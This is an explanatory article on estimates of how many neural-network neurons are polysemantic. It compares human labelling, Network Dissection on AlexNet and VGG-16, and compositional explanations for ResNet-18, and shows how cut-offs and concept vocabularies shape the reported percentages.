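# Estimates of what fraction of neural network neurons are polysemantic

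## What it means to count polysemantic neurons

A polysemantic neuron is a unit in an artificial neural network that responds to several unrelated things, such as cat faces and the fronts of cars. Several research groups have estimated what share of a network's neurons are polysemantic, or what share have a meaning that a person can describe. Their figures range from under 1% to over 70%, both because the networks differ and because the researchers counted different things. Interpreting these figures requires knowing what a neuron is and the criteria for deciding whether it has one meaning or several.

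The question of how many neurons are polysemantic comes from interpretability, which tries to explain a network's behaviour from its internal parts. If every neuron represented one thing, researchers could study the network neuron by neuron. Polysemantic neurons undermine this approach because each represents several things. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020), an essay on the inner workings of image models, points out that when two neurons with five meanings each are connected, the connection represents 25 pairings that nobody can consider separately.

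### Neurons, activations and top examples

A neural network processes its input in layers. Each layer takes a list of numbers from the layer before, forms weighted sums of them, and passes each sum through a simple non-linear function. A common one, ReLU, replaces negative numbers with zero. A neuron is one position in the resulting list, and its activation is the number at that position for a given input. Researchers say a neuron fires when its activation is high. In a language model, the input is text cut into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and each neuron has a separate activation at each token. In a convolutional network, a long-standing design for images, each layer applies the same weights everywhere in the image. A neuron there means one channel with its whole activation map, the grid of numbers showing how strongly the channel responds at each place.

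*Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues, 2023), a study of language models, uses the word "neuron" only for values that come straight out of a non-linear function. Other lists of numbers inside a language model pass only through linear steps. One could rotate their axes, adjust the next set of weights to match, and get essentially the same outputs, so there is no particular reason for a single position in such a list to have a meaning of its own. When a non-linear function acts on each position separately, rotating the axes would generally change the outputs, which makes it plausible, though by no means certain, that single positions correspond to single concepts.

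To find out what a neuron responds to, researchers usually run the network on a large collection of images or texts and look at the inputs that activated the neuron most, called its top-activating examples. A person or machine then searches these for a common theme. *Deciphering Functions of Neurons in Vision-Language Models* (2025), which examines a model that takes both images and text, uses the top 50 samples. One neuron in that model responded strongly only to the parts of images that showed lamps, while another responded to people in some images and to a bracket in others.

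### One concept or several

The best-known polysemantic neuron is 4e:55 in InceptionV1, a network that classifies photographs. Olah and colleagues report that it responds to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. They used feature visualization, a technique that adjusts an image until it makes the neuron fire strongly. The resulting images showed cat eyes and whiskers, furry legs and shiny car fronts, with no sign of a subtle property that cats and cars share. InceptionV1 also has monosemantic neurons, which respond to one coherent concept. Its curve detectors, for example, each fire on curved lines of a particular radius and orientation.

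Language models also have both kinds. In a small model with a single layer of 512 neurons, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) found a neuron that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests (the messages browsers send to request web pages) and Korean text (*Towards Monosemanticity*). Gurnee and colleagues, by contrast, found a neuron that fires on French text. Fixing its activation at zero made the model worse at predicting French but hardly changed its performance on other text. In their smallest model, which has about 12,000 neurons, this raised the prediction error on French sequences by 8% on average.

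Even so, they do not claim to have proved that the French neuron is monosemantic. It also fires on French names within text in other languages, and a sample of ordinary size might miss a second, very rare trigger. Two unrelated triggers are enough to show that a neuron is polysemantic, but showing that it is monosemantic would require ruling out every other unrelated trigger. This asymmetry affects every estimate, since more searching tends to move neurons into the polysemantic class unless somebody notices a common theme that earlier observers missed.

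Superposition is the leading proposed cause of polysemantic neurons. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) showed that very small networks can represent more concepts than they have neurons by giving each concept its own combination of neurons, so that one neuron helps represent several concepts. In full-sized networks, polysemantic neurons have been observed, but superposition is a hypothesis about why they exist. Bricken and colleagues found polysemantic neurons even in models they had trained to keep only one neuron active at a time, where superposition cannot occur.

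### The trouble with "unrelated"

A neuron that fires on photographs of both cats and dogs is monosemantic if "mammal" counts as one concept, but polysemantic if each species counts as a separate concept. It would help to know whether the neuron also fires on horses, but someone would still have to choose which set of concepts to use, because the activations don't determine that choice.

Researchers call a neuron faceted if it responds to different things with a shared meaning. Gurnee and colleagues give the example of a cutlery neuron that fires on knives, forks and spoons, whereas their example of a polysemantic neuron fires on dice and poetry. They admit that the distinction is subjective for now, because nobody has precisely defined what it means for two things to share a meaning. *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* (2022) traces the idea to 2016 work on "multifaceted"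 neurons, which fire on many different types of feature, and reserves "polysemantic" for neurons whose features are unrelated.

Knowing how a neuron is wired does not always settle whether it is polysemantic. InceptionV1 has a neuron for dog heads that fires whichever way the dog is facing. Olah and colleagues traced its inputs and found that the network first detects left-facing and right-facing heads along two separate pathways, which inhibit each other, and then joins them. The neuron is mechanically a union of two cases, but almost everybody would still say that it has one meaning, because people have the concept of a dog's head.

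More formal definitions still leave it unclear which neurons count as polysemantic. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu et al., 2026) defines a neuron as polysemantic if two distinct concepts each produce a large activation and if interventions on those activations change the model's behaviour in ways associated with both concepts. The causal condition makes the definition stricter, since top-activating examples alone cannot satisfy it. But the formal statement uses "distinct" where the surrounding discussion uses "unrelated". Knives and forks are distinct, so the formal statement, read literally, makes the cutlery neuron polysemantic. The survey also allows for concepts that have no natural human description, so a neuron whose triggers look unrelated might still represent a single concept.

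*Monosemantic* has no settled definition either. *Getting Monosemantic About Monosemanticity* lists five criteria in current use: a unit fires on a coherent set of inputs, reliably detects a particular concept, has a short description in ordinary language, plays a single causal role, or cannot be split into smaller components. A unit can meet one criterion and fail another.

The number of neurons counted as polysemantic can depend heavily on the definition. *Neurons Speak in Ranges* (2025) uses a purely statistical definition, under which a neuron is polysemantic if it is among the 30% most strongly activated neurons for more than one class of text. In the language model GPT-2, the lists of such neurons for favourable and unfavourable film reviews from the IMDB dataset overlapped by more than 60%. Two lists drawn at random would share about 30% of their members. A neuron that responds to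 film reviews in general, or to expressions of opinion, would also appear in both lists, and most people would call such a neuron faceted at worst.

### Five choices behind every figure

A prevalence figure is the share of a stated population of neurons that a study puts in one class. Researchers cannot test every neuron on every possible input, so the figure depends on which neurons they sample, which inputs they use, and which part of the activation range they examine. It also depends on who or what judges the neurons and where the researchers set the cut-off.

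Sampling matters because neurons are not all alike. Gurnee and colleagues looked for neurons that predict a chosen property of the text, so the clean examples they found show that such neurons exist, but not how common they are. Depth also matters, since the weights in their models suggest that the first quarter of the layers relies on superposition much more than the rest. Model size matters too. *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale* (Dravid, Bahri and colleagues, 2026) studied neurons whose activation patterns recur in independently trained models, using language models of up to 30 billion parameters. These recurring neurons become more selective as models grow, but their number rises only as the total number of neurons raised to a power between about 0.5 and 0.7. A model with ten times as many neurons has roughly three to five times as many recurring ones, so their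 share falls to between a third and a half of what it was. Recurrence does not translate directly into a count of polysemantic neurons, but these results are a good reason not to apply a figure from a small model to a large one.

The choice of inputs can change whether a neuron appears polysemantic. One neuron in the smallest model that Gurnee and colleagues examined fires on a huge variety of unrelated word sequences, including "prime factors" and "International Coven". But in 16 of its top 20 examples from a collection of 10 billion tokens, it fires on the letters "he" in German words that begin with "Schönhe". Someone who saw only those 20 examples would probably conclude that the neuron responds to a narrow set of German words.

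That neuron's other meanings appear at lower activations, which is why the activation range matters separately from the inputs. In *Softmax Linear Units* (2022), Elhage, Hume and colleagues had people rate language-model neurons based on about 20 highlighted snippets per neuron. They later warned that top examples reveal only whether a neuron is monosemantic when it fires strongly. They had hoped that this would be a good guide to its behaviour in general, but further experiments made them less optimistic.

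Judges differ in which themes they can recognise and which exceptions they will overlook. A person may spot a theme that no list of labels contains, or may miss one for lack of time or knowledge. An automatic comparison with labelled images can find only the concepts that somebody labelled. People also disagree. In the study by Elhage and colleagues, one rater seems to have applied a stricter standard than the others and was less willing to overlook weak activations.

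The count also depends on the cut-off. The raters marked a neuron as interpretable if a single rule or category explained at least 80% of its strongest firings. The "Schönhe" neuron would pass despite its unrelated triggers, because sixteen out of twenty is exactly 80%, but it would fail if the cut-off were 90%.

### Why "not interpretable" does not mean polysemantic

Many studies count interpretable neurons, meaning those for which a given judge found an acceptable description under a given rule. The raters in *Softmax Linear Units*, for instance, accepted about 35% of the neurons in ordinary language models. The other 65% were not necessarily polysemantic, because a neuron can fail the test for other reasons.

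Some of the neurons that fail are no doubt polysemantic, but others may respond to a single concept that the judge did not recognise. Olah and colleagues were at first confused by a family of neurons in InceptionV1 that turned out to fire where there is fine detail on one side and smooth texture on the other, which helps find the edge of an object against a blurred background. Before anyone understood this, a rater would have had to mark them as uninterpretable. Elhage and colleagues allow that some neurons may represent "alien features", which are coherent but hard for people to understand. They also expected their test to miss some neurons with a simple explanation, because a rater had only one or two minutes for each.

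Voita, Ferrando and Nalmpantis (2023), in *Neurons in Large Language Models*, studied OPT, a family of models from Meta, and found neurons whose firing depends on a token's position in the text and hardly, if at all, on what the text says. Some fire only within certain ranges of positions. These neurons have a definite role, but a judge who compares the highlighted words in snippets of text will find no theme in them.

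Another group of neurons hardly ever fires. In some layers of the largest OPT model (2022, 66 billion parameters), Voita and colleagues found that more than 70% of neurons never activated on a sample of over 20 million tokens. These neurons were all in the first half of the network. They may be dead, meaning that no input can activate them, or they may respond to patterns so rare that none occurred in the sample, in which case they could be among the most specific neurons in the model. Newer models also have inactive neurons. *Sparser, Faster, Lighter Transformer Language Models* (2026) reports that, at the setting it recommends, over 30% of neurons stayed inactive throughout a training step of about a million tokens. The two percentages are not comparable, because the newer models were trained with a penalty that pushes activations towards zero, and a million tokens is a much shorter test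 than 20 million.

The estimate also depends on whether a study counts neurons that never fire. If 30 neurons in a layer of 100 never fire and a judge finds 35 of the others interpretable, the interpretable share is 35% of the whole layer but 50% of the neurons that fire. A study could fairly report either number. The other 35 neurons that fire may be polysemantic, or they may each have a single meaning that the judge didn't recognise, or there may be some of each.

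An 80% rule can also miss polysemantic neurons. It would count the "Schönhe" neuron as interpretable, even though that neuron is highly polysemantic. Because the 35% includes some polysemantic neurons and the 65% includes some neurons of other kinds, the true share of polysemantic neurons could be above or below 65%.

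## Human labels and concept matching on the same image network: AlexNet

AlexNet is an image classifier from 2012 with five convolutional layers, conv1 to conv5. Researchers have labelled its neurons both by asking people and by automatic matching. In a version that recognises scenes, people found an acceptable description for 76% of the neurons in conv5. Network Dissection, an automatic method, matched 39% of the neurons in a separately trained copy of that layer to a labelled concept. Lowering the method's cut-off slightly would close most of the gap.

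### How people labelled the neurons

Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2014) collected the human descriptions in *Object Detectors Emerge in Deep Scene CNNs*. They used a copy of AlexNet trained on Places205, a set of 2.4 million photographs of 205 kinds of scene, such as kitchens and corridors. For each neuron, workers on the online marketplace Amazon Mechanical Turk saw the 60 images that activated it most, cropped to the region it responded to. The workers described the common theme in their own words, marked the images that did not fit, and assigned the theme to one of six groups, ranging from simple elements and colours to whole scenes. To catch careless work, the researchers added three images that activated the neuron very weakly, and workers could not submit until they had marked these as misfits. In each layer, about 60% of neurons had a theme that fitted more than 75% of the images.

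*Network Dissection* (Bau, Zhou and colleagues, 2017) reused these descriptions to test its automatic method. *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (Zhou, Bau and colleagues, 2017) describes the procedure in more detail. Three raters had each written a short phrase for every neuron and stated their confidence in it. The researchers kept the most common phrase or, if the raters disagreed, the one with the highest confidence. They then showed other raters 15 images with the neuron's most active patches highlighted and asked whether the phrase described most of the patches. A neuron counted as interpretable if these raters accepted its phrase.

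The table gives the results for AlexNet trained on Places205. The last two columns cover only the interpretable neurons and show how often a second group of raters accepted the human phrase and how often raters accepted the label from Network Dissection. The raters did not know which labels came from people.

| Layer | Interpretable neurons | Share of layer | Human phrase accepted | Automatic label accepted |
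|---|---|---|---|---|
| conv1 | 57 of 96 | 59% | 82% | 37% |
| conv2 | 126 of 256 | 49% | 76% | 56% |
| conv3 | 247 of 384 | 64% | 83% | 54% |
| conv4 | 258 of 384 | 67% | 82% | 59% |
| conv5 | 194 of 256 | 76% | 91% | 71% |

Over all five layers, 882 of 1,376 neurons (64%) were interpretable. That share would have been lower if the researchers had counted only neurons whose phrases the second group also accepted. The second group accepted 76% of the phrases in conv2, which would lower that layer's interpretable share from 49% to about 37%. In conv5 the share would fall from 76% to about 69%. These figures are rough because the two papers describe the acceptance rates slightly differently, one as a share of labels and the other as an average of positive votes.

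Also, a phrase only had to describe most of the 15 patches, so a neuron with eight patches of cats and seven of cars could count as a cat neuron. The 194 interpretable neurons in conv5 may therefore include polysemantic ones.

### How Network Dissection matches a neuron to a concept

Network Dissection replaces the rater's free description with a fixed list of concepts. The list comes from Broden, a dataset that Bau and colleagues assembled from five existing collections of labelled images. It has 63,305 images and 1,197 concepts, which include objects, parts of objects, scenes, materials, textures and colours. In most images, the labels mark which pixels belong to each concept, but scene and texture labels apply to the whole image. Software gave every pixel one of eleven colour names.

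The researchers run all these images through the network and record each neuron's activation at every position. They then give each neuron its own threshold, set so that its activation exceeds it at only 0.5% of positions across the dataset. Every neuron therefore has the same number of "active" positions, however strongly it tends to fire.

The activation map in conv5 has only 13 by 13 positions, while the labels follow individual pixels, so the next step enlarges the map to the size of the labels and fills in the new positions with weighted averages of their neighbours. The pixels where the enlarged map reaches the threshold form the neuron's mask.

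The score for a neuron and a concept is the intersection over union (IoU) of the mask and the concept's labelled pixels:

IoU = Σ |M ∩ L| / Σ |M ∪ L|

M is the mask in one image, L is the set of pixels with the concept's label, the bars denote the number of pixels, and the sums are over images. If a neuron's masks cover 1,000 pixels in total, lamps cover 2,000, and 300 pixels are in both, the union is 2,700 pixels and the IoU is 0.11.

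The sums leave out images that have no label of the concept's type. For example, many Broden images show textures but have no texture labels. Without this exclusion, a neuron that detects stripes would score lower for firing on a striped awning in a photograph with no texture labels.

A neuron counts as a detector if its IoU with some concept exceeds 0.04. When several concepts exceed this threshold, the researchers keep only the highest-scoring one. To compare networks, they count the distinct concepts that a layer's detectors cover, so ten grass detectors add only one to the total.

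The method can't identify polysemantic neurons because it keeps only one label per neuron. Zhou and colleagues mention a neuron in GoogLeNet, another image classifier, that activates on white ellipsoids and jets. They describe it as generalising a concept, though someone else might call it polysemantic. On their project page, Bau and colleagues label the same neuron an aeroplane detector, with an IoU of 0.144, well above the cut-off. Later researchers have matched neurons to combinations of concepts, so a neuron's label can include more than one trigger.

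Neurons with a single meaning can also fail to match a Broden label. Zhou and colleagues give the examples of a neuron that detects the corner of a room, which Broden has no label for, and one that detects the legs of wooden stools, which would overlap too little with "chair".

### What a cut-off of 0.04 permits

An IoU of 0.04 requires very little overlap. If the mask and the concept have the same area and share a fraction f of it, their overlap is f times that area and their union is 2 − f times that area, so the IoU is f / (2 − f). This equals 0.04 when f is 1/13, or about 8%. A neuron could therefore pass as a lamp detector while 92% of its mask lay on other things. It could also exceed the cut-off for twelve non-overlapping concepts, each as large as its mask, and Network Dissection would still record only one label.

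*Are there any 'object detectors' in the hidden layers of CNNs trained* (2020) reports that neurons previously labeled bus detectors were somewhat sensitive to buses but had a high false-alarm rate.

Even so, an IoU of 0.04 is far above chance. If a mask covering 0.5% of pixels were placed at random, its expected IoU with a concept covering a share q of pixels would be about 0.005q / (0.005 + 0.995q), which never exceeds 0.005. When the mask and the concept cover equal areas, the mask of a neuron at the cut-off contains about 15 times as much of the concept as a random mask would. Neurons that pass the cut-off therefore have a real association with a concept, but it can be weak, and they can also be associated with other concepts.

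Whether a neuron passes the cut-off also depends on how many pixels the concept covers. The overlap can't be larger than the mask, and the union can't be smaller than the concept. If the mask covers 0.5% of pixels and the concept covers a larger share q, the IoU is at most 0.005/q. A neuron that fired only on a concept covering 20% of all pixels would therefore score at most 0.025 and fail. No concept that covers more than 12.5% of pixels can pass. A concept that covers less than 0.02% can't pass either, because the mask would be more than 25 times larger than the concept.

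The correction for missing labels changes these limits because it measures both shares only within images that have the right type of label. Broden has 47 textures with an average of 140 images each, so roughly a tenth of its images have texture labels. If a neuron fired only in those images, its mask would cover about 5% of their pixels, and no texture would be too common to pass.

For colours the correction makes no difference, because every pixel has a colour label. The eleven colours cover 9% of pixels on average, so a perfect detector for a colour of average frequency would score 0.055. A perfect detector for a colour covering more than an eighth of pixels would fail. This matters most in the early layers. Raters identified 36 of the 57 interpretable neurons in conv1 as colour neurons, and they accepted the automatic label for only 44% of those. Bau and colleagues attribute the poor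 labels in conv1 to the limited range of colours and textures in Broden, but the cap on scores for common colours probably contributes, since a worse label can score higher if its concept covers a smaller area.

The size of the mask affects which meaning a neuron appears to have. Zhou and colleagues tried masks that kept between the top 0.25% and the top 4% of positions, and larger masks gave more neurons generic labels such as colours and textures. At the usual 0.5%, one neuron matched paintings and another matched horses, but both matched "brown" best when the mask included weaker activations. This is partly arithmetic, because a mask that covers 4% of pixels can score eight times as high against a very common concept as one that covers 0.5%. But it may also reflect a real difference between what these neurons respond to strongly and what they respond to at all.

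### Comparing the automatic and human counts

In the slides for a talk on *Network Dissection*, Zhou, Bau and colleagues count 81 detectors, covering 40 distinct concepts, among the 256 neurons of AlexNet's conv5. This count measures something different from the count of 194 neurons that people found interpretable. It appears to leave out textures, scenes, parts, materials and colours, because the slide's heading is "Histogram of object detectors" and its examples are all objects. The network also learned 365 scene categories, so it was trained on Places365, whereas the raters judged a network trained on Places205.

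A neuron-by-neuron list from the same group, MIT CSAIL's *99/256 units covering 61 concepts with IoU ≥ 0.04*, is a closer match. It covers AlexNet trained on Places205. Of its 99 detectors, 51 have object labels, 36 have texture labels, and 12 have labels for scenes, parts, materials or a colour. The table lists the conv5 counts and what each includes.

| Judge | Training set | Concepts counted | Neurons | Share |
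|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human raters | Places205 | All types | 194 of 256 | 76% |
| Network Dissection | Places205 | All types | 99 of 256 | 39% |
| Human raters | Places205 | Objects only | 114 of 256 | 45% |
| Network Dissection | Places205 | Objects only | 51 of 256 | 20% |
| Network Dissection | Places365 | Objects only | 81 of 256 | 32% |

In a like-for-like comparison, people accepted about twice as many neurons as Network Dissection did. The difference between the two training sets is consistent with Bau and colleagues' finding that networks trained on Places365 had more distinct detectors than those trained on Places205.

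Even the Places205 rows come from separate training runs, so their results can't be compared neuron by neuron. For example, neuron 13 detects table lamps in the network that people labelled, but its best match in the automatic list is "building". The totals should still be comparable, because Zhou and colleagues trained AlexNet several times from different random starting weights and found similar numbers of detectors each time.

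Human raters and Network Dissection also differ in the kinds of concepts they assign to neurons. Raters labelled 23 neurons in conv5 as texture detectors, compared with 36 for Network Dissection, even though raters found nearly twice as many interpretable neurons overall. Some neurons fit either kind of label. For example, raters described one neuron in conv4 as a window detector, while Network Dissection matched it to a chequered texture.

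The choice of cut-off accounts for much of the remaining gap. MIT CSAIL's list gives the best score for each of the 256 neurons, rounded to two decimal places, so the neurons can be recounted at other cut-offs. Only 17 neurons (7%) score 0.10 or more, while 85 (33%) score at least 0.05 and 171 (67%) score at least 0.03. The last figure is fairly close to the human one. Bau and colleagues chose 0.04 to compare networks, and report that the networks rank in the same order at other cut-offs. That is a reasonable justification for using 0.04 to compare networks, but not for using it to estimate what share of neurons are interpretable.

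Some neurons below the cut-off probably have correct labels. Raters accepted the automatic label for 71% of the 194 interpretable neurons in conv5, which is about 138 neurons if the rate applies to all of them, but only 99 neurons pass the cut-off in the automatic list. The cut-off also seems to admit some neurons that fire mostly on something other than their label.

Human raters also found more detectors than the automatic method in an earlier layer, conv3. They identified 64% of units as detectors, while MIT CSAIL reports that the automatic method identified 101 of 384 (26%), covering 38 concepts, at a threshold of IoU ≥ 0.04.

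Another weakness of counting neurons above 0.04 is that many pass when the network has barely started training. MIT CSAIL's *166/384 units covering 20 concepts with IoU ≥ 0.04* shows that 43% of conv4 neurons already pass after 1,108 of 300,000 training steps. Zhou and colleagues date the first object and part detectors to about step 10,000. Many of the neurons that pass so early are labeled "grass", which Broden classes as an object, but a neuron could match grass fairly well by responding to green or to fine texture.

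During training, the number of distinct concepts matched by conv5 neurons more than doubled, while the share of neurons that matched a concept rose only slightly. MIT CSAIL reports "88/256 units covering 29 concepts with IoU ≥ 0.04" early in training, which is 34% of the layer's neurons. By the end, 39% of neurons met that threshold, and they covered 61 concepts. The researchers had good reason to prefer distinct concepts as a measure of what a network has learned, but a prevalence estimate requires a count of neurons.

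### The rotation test

Earlier researchers had reported that single neurons were no more interpretable than random combinations of neurons. If that were true, there would be little point in asking what fraction of neurons, in particular, are polysemantic. Bau and colleagues tested the claim by applying a random rotation to the output of conv5 in an AlexNet trained on Places205.

At each position in an image, the activations of the 256 neurons are the coordinates of a point in a 256-dimensional space. The researchers multiplied these coordinates by a random orthogonal matrix, which rotates the space while preserving distances and angles. Each new coordinate is a weighted sum of all 256 original activations. The researchers then ran Network Dissection on the new coordinates as if each were a neuron's activation.

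The full rotation reduced the number of distinct concepts with a detector by 80%. Partial rotations reduced it less, and the reduction grew with the size of the rotation. Zhou and colleagues repeated the full rotation ten times on networks trained on Places365 and on ImageNet, a set of photographs labelled by object, and interpretability dropped in both.

The rotation does not destroy any information, because the next layer could undo it. Zhou and colleagues also checked that a network can learn from rotated activations. They took an AlexNet that classified Places365 scenes with 50.3% accuracy, froze its lower layers, and retrained the upper ones. Accuracy rose to 51.9% with the original activations and to 51.7% with rotated ones, although the rotated version was much harder to interpret neuron by neuron.

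The test is good evidence that AlexNet's neurons line up with human concepts much better than random directions do, but weak evidence about how many neurons are polysemantic. If every neuron in conv5 responded to exactly two unrelated concepts, a random rotation would blend all 256 neurons, and with them hundreds of concepts, so the number of detectors would still fall sharply. The result is therefore compatible with every neuron in the layer being polysemantic, as long as each responds to far fewer concepts than a random mixture of the whole layer does.

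The 80% also can't be read as a share of neurons, because it refers to distinct concepts. Some random mixtures pass the cut-off too. In MIT CSAIL's *49/384 units covering 17 concepts with IoU ≥ 0.04*, which appears to cover a rotated copy of conv4, 13% of the mixtures pass. Many of these match the texture "grid", with scores as high as 0.17. So even a neuron that scores several times the cut-off may not have a meaning that a random mixture would lack.

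### The follow-up on VGG-16

In *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network*, Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2020) applied a revised version of the method to VGG-16, a deeper image classifier with 13 convolutional layers, trained on Places365. They replaced Broden's hand-labelled images with a segmentation network, which predicts each pixel's labels, so they could test neurons on new images without labelling them by hand. The list of concepts grew to 1,825, and they kept the top 1% of positions instead of the top 0.5%. The cut-off remained 0.04.

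The larger masks allow more common concepts to pass, those covering up to 25% of pixels instead of 12.5%. The predicted labels also add errors. The segmentation network's average IoU on objects is only 23.4%, so a neuron that detected an object perfectly might still score poorly against those labels.

In the last convolutional layer, which has 512 neurons, the researchers found matches for 51 object classes, 22 parts, 12 materials and 8 colours, a total of 93 concepts. Each neuron has only one label, so at least 93 neurons, or 18% of the layer, must have passed. The actual share is higher because several concepts matched more than one neuron.

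One of these neurons, number 150, matches aeroplanes with an IoU of 0.09, a fairly good score that is more than twice the cut-off. Bau and colleagues used its peak activation to separate the two aeroplane classes in ImageNet from the other objects, with a balanced accuracy of 85.6%, where guessing would give 50%. The neuron is clearly sensitive to aeroplanes, but it makes a fair number of mistakes.

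The researchers also set neurons to zero one at a time to see which scene classes the network became worse at recognising. The neurons that mattered to many classes tended to have the highest IoU scores. A neuron can matter to many classes without being polysemantic, because a single concept can help identify many scenes. A snow detector helps the network recognise ski resorts, and it could help with any other scene where there is snow on the ground.

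## Matching neurons to combinations of concepts: the 31% figure for ResNet-18

In *Compositional Explanations of Neurons*, Mu and Andreas (2020) extended Network Dissection, which gives each neuron one label, by matching neurons to combinations of concepts, such as "water or river, but not blue". They inspected a random sample of 128 neurons from the last convolutional layer of ResNet-18, an image classifier, and judged 31% of them polysemantic. The figure would rise to 53% if they also counted neurons that respond to a visual pattern the dataset has no word for.

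### How the search builds a formula

The layer has 512 neurons and is part of a network trained on Places365 scene categories. Mu and Andreas kept Network Dissection's masks and IoU scores. The labels come from ADE20K, a collection of scene photographs within Broden, and cover 1,105 scenes, objects, parts and colours.

Mu and Andreas score formulas as well as single concepts. A formula joins concepts with AND, OR and NOT, which work pixel by pixel. "Water OR river" covers every pixel that has either label, and adding "AND NOT blue" removes the blue ones. Trying every possible formula would take far too long, so they use beam search. At each step, the search extends each candidate by one concept in every allowed way and keeps the ten results with the highest IoU, until the formulas contain ten concepts. In their example, neuron 483, "water" scores 0.14, "water OR river" scores 0.15, and "(water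 OR river) AND NOT blue" scores 0.16.

The gain can be much larger, as with neuron 106, whose best single label is "bullring", with an IoU of only 0.05. A formula of three concepts raises the IoU to 0.12, and one of ten raises it to 0.17. The longest formula covers bullrings, pitches, baseball fields and several kinds of court, and excludes football fields and railings. The neuron evidently detects sports fields in general, apart from football fields, so "bullring" was too narrow a label. Most people would call this neuron monosemantic even though its formula lists eight alternatives, so a long formula does not by itself show that a neuron has several meanings.

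Over the whole layer, the mean IoU rose from 0.059 with single concepts to 0.099 with up to ten, and longer formulas added little. Some rise was inevitable, because a search that allows up to ten concepts can still choose the best single one. But the formulas also distinguish neurons that would get the same label from Network Dissection. "Pool table" was the best single label for 15 neurons, but no two neurons had the same ten-concept formula.

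A concept can enter a formula on fairly weak evidence. Suppose the mask and the current formula share I pixels and together cover U pixels. Adding a concept with OR brings in a new pixels inside the mask and b new pixels outside it, so the IoU becomes:

(I + a) / (U + b)

This is an improvement whenever a/b is greater than the current IoU, I/U. If the current IoU is 0.06, a new concept needs only slightly more than six pixels inside the mask for every hundred outside. The neuron may therefore fail to fire on most instances of the concept. A person has to look at the formula and the images to decide what the neuron responds to.

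### What the inspection found

Mu and Andreas did this themselves for the 128 sampled neurons, using the ten-concept formulas. They judged that 88 neurons (69%) had learned a meaningful combination of concepts and that the other 40 (31%) responded to at least some unrelated concepts. The table divides the 88 neurons into their three groups. Its examples show three-concept formulas for brevity.

| Verdict | Neurons | Share of sample | Example |
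|---|---|---|---|
| Meaningful, with related words | 50 | 39% | sink OR bathtub OR toilet |
| Meaningful, with unrelated words but a shared visual pattern | 28 | 22% | cradle OR autobus OR fire escape |
| Meaningful, as a narrower version of a labelled concept | 10 | 8% | (water OR river) AND NOT blue |
| Polysemantic | 40 | 31% | operating room OR castle OR bathroom |

Because the sample is a quarter of the layer, the margin of error from sampling is only about seven percentage points. An appendix gives formulas and verdicts for neurons 0 to 39, which Mu and Andreas list in numerical order to show that they didn't cherry-pick examples. They call at least 13 of these 40 neurons polysemantic, or about a third, which is consistent with the 31% figure.

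In the same list, the IoU cut-off of 0.04 does little to separate polysemantic neurons from the rest. With single labels, 26 of the 40 neurons reach it, including seven of the 13 that Mu and Andreas call polysemantic. One of those seven, neuron 31, matches "pool table" with an IoU of 0.106, the second-highest single-label score in the list, while a neuron that they consider a coherent detector of bridges scores 0.035 and fails. With three-concept formulas, 38 of the 40 pass. Using the cut-off to count interpretable neurons would therefore give 65% with single labels and 95% with three-concept formulas for the same 40 neurons.

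The length of the formula can also affect whether a neuron is judged polysemantic. Neuron 16's three-concept formula lists ice rinks, basketball courts and martial arts gyms, so the neuron looks like a detector of indoor sports halls. The ten-concept formula adds windmills, aircraft hangars and fire escapes, among others, and the IoU rises from 0.064 to 0.112. Mu and Andreas class the neuron as polysemantic, but someone who saw only the shorter formula would probably have disagreed.

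### Counting by words alone

The 28 neurons with unrelated words are the hardest to classify. One neuron's formula names cradles, buses and fire escapes, which have little in common, but Mu and Andreas saw that the neuron was responding to vertical rails. Broden has no label for vertical rails, so the search used objects that have them. Someone who read only the formula would call this neuron polysemantic. Counting all 28 neurons as polysemantic would raise the polysemantic share to 68 of 128, or 53%.

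I would give the lower figure more weight because it is closer to what "polysemantic" normally means. A neuron that detects vertical rails has one meaning whether or not somebody labelled rails in a dataset. But a person who looks for a shared pattern can often find one. For example, one neuron in the appendix has a formula that includes boats, lighthouses, cannons and roller coasters, and Mu and Andreas describe it as a detector of "complex white structures". That may be right, but the description is loose enough to cover many unrelated things.

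The 53% is also only a rough result for a rule based on words, because Mu and Andreas did not sort the neurons by words alone. The formulas for neurons 3 and 17 both consist largely of words for auditoriums, cinemas, conference centres and silver screens. Yet they describe neuron 3 as a detector of screens, with related words, and neuron 17 as a detector of flat areas, with unrelated words. Anyone who saw only the formulas would surely have put both neurons in the same group.

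Not every neuron in this group reflects a word missing from the vocabulary. Neuron 32 responds to red things, and its best single label is "red". The longer formulas replace this label with fire stations, bullrings and boxing rings, which score higher because they fit the mask better.

### Changing the vocabulary

*Open Vocabulary Compositional Explanations for Neuron Alignment* (La Rosa and Gilpin, 2025) makes it possible to test what the vocabulary contributes. A user supplies any list of concepts and a segmentation model finds them in the images, so nobody has to label pixels by hand. La Rosa and Gilpin applied this method to a ResNet-18 trained on Places365 and compared the resulting formulas with those based on ADE20K's human labels. Both versions used the same concept names and allowed up to three concepts per formula.

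For the highest of the five activation ranges examined, the two versions shared only 56% of their concepts. Some of the differences were trivial, such as "CD player" in one formula and "video player" in the other. In other cases the formulas named different objects, but the images had a similar pattern that the listed concepts could not describe. This kind of disagreement would matter more to someone judging by the words than to someone judging by the images.

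Adding concepts to the list can improve a neuron's formula. La Rosa and Gilpin noticed that neuron 1 seemed to respond to shops and shop windows. Their version of ADE20K had no labels for these, so both methods had matched the neuron to related concepts such as "trade name". When they added the missing concepts, the new formula included them and had a higher IoU. Mu and Andreas, whose version of the dataset had a "shop window" label, placed neuron 1, probably the same neuron, among those with related words. Without such labels, it could easily have ended up in a different group.

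New words do not solve everything, because current segmentation models are much better at finding objects than abstract patterns. La Rosa and Gilpin say that finding patterns will require further advances in segmentation. Many of the 28 neurons seem to detect patterns such as vertical rails or horizontal lines.

### What the formulas leave unexplained

Even with ten concepts, the mean IoU is 0.099. At that IoU, a mask and a formula covering equal areas would share 18% of their pixels. Mu and Andreas suggest three reasons for the remaining mismatch: noisy activations, mistakes by the neuron, and concepts missing from Broden. The mask's fixed size must also contribute, because it limits the score of any formula that covers many pixels.

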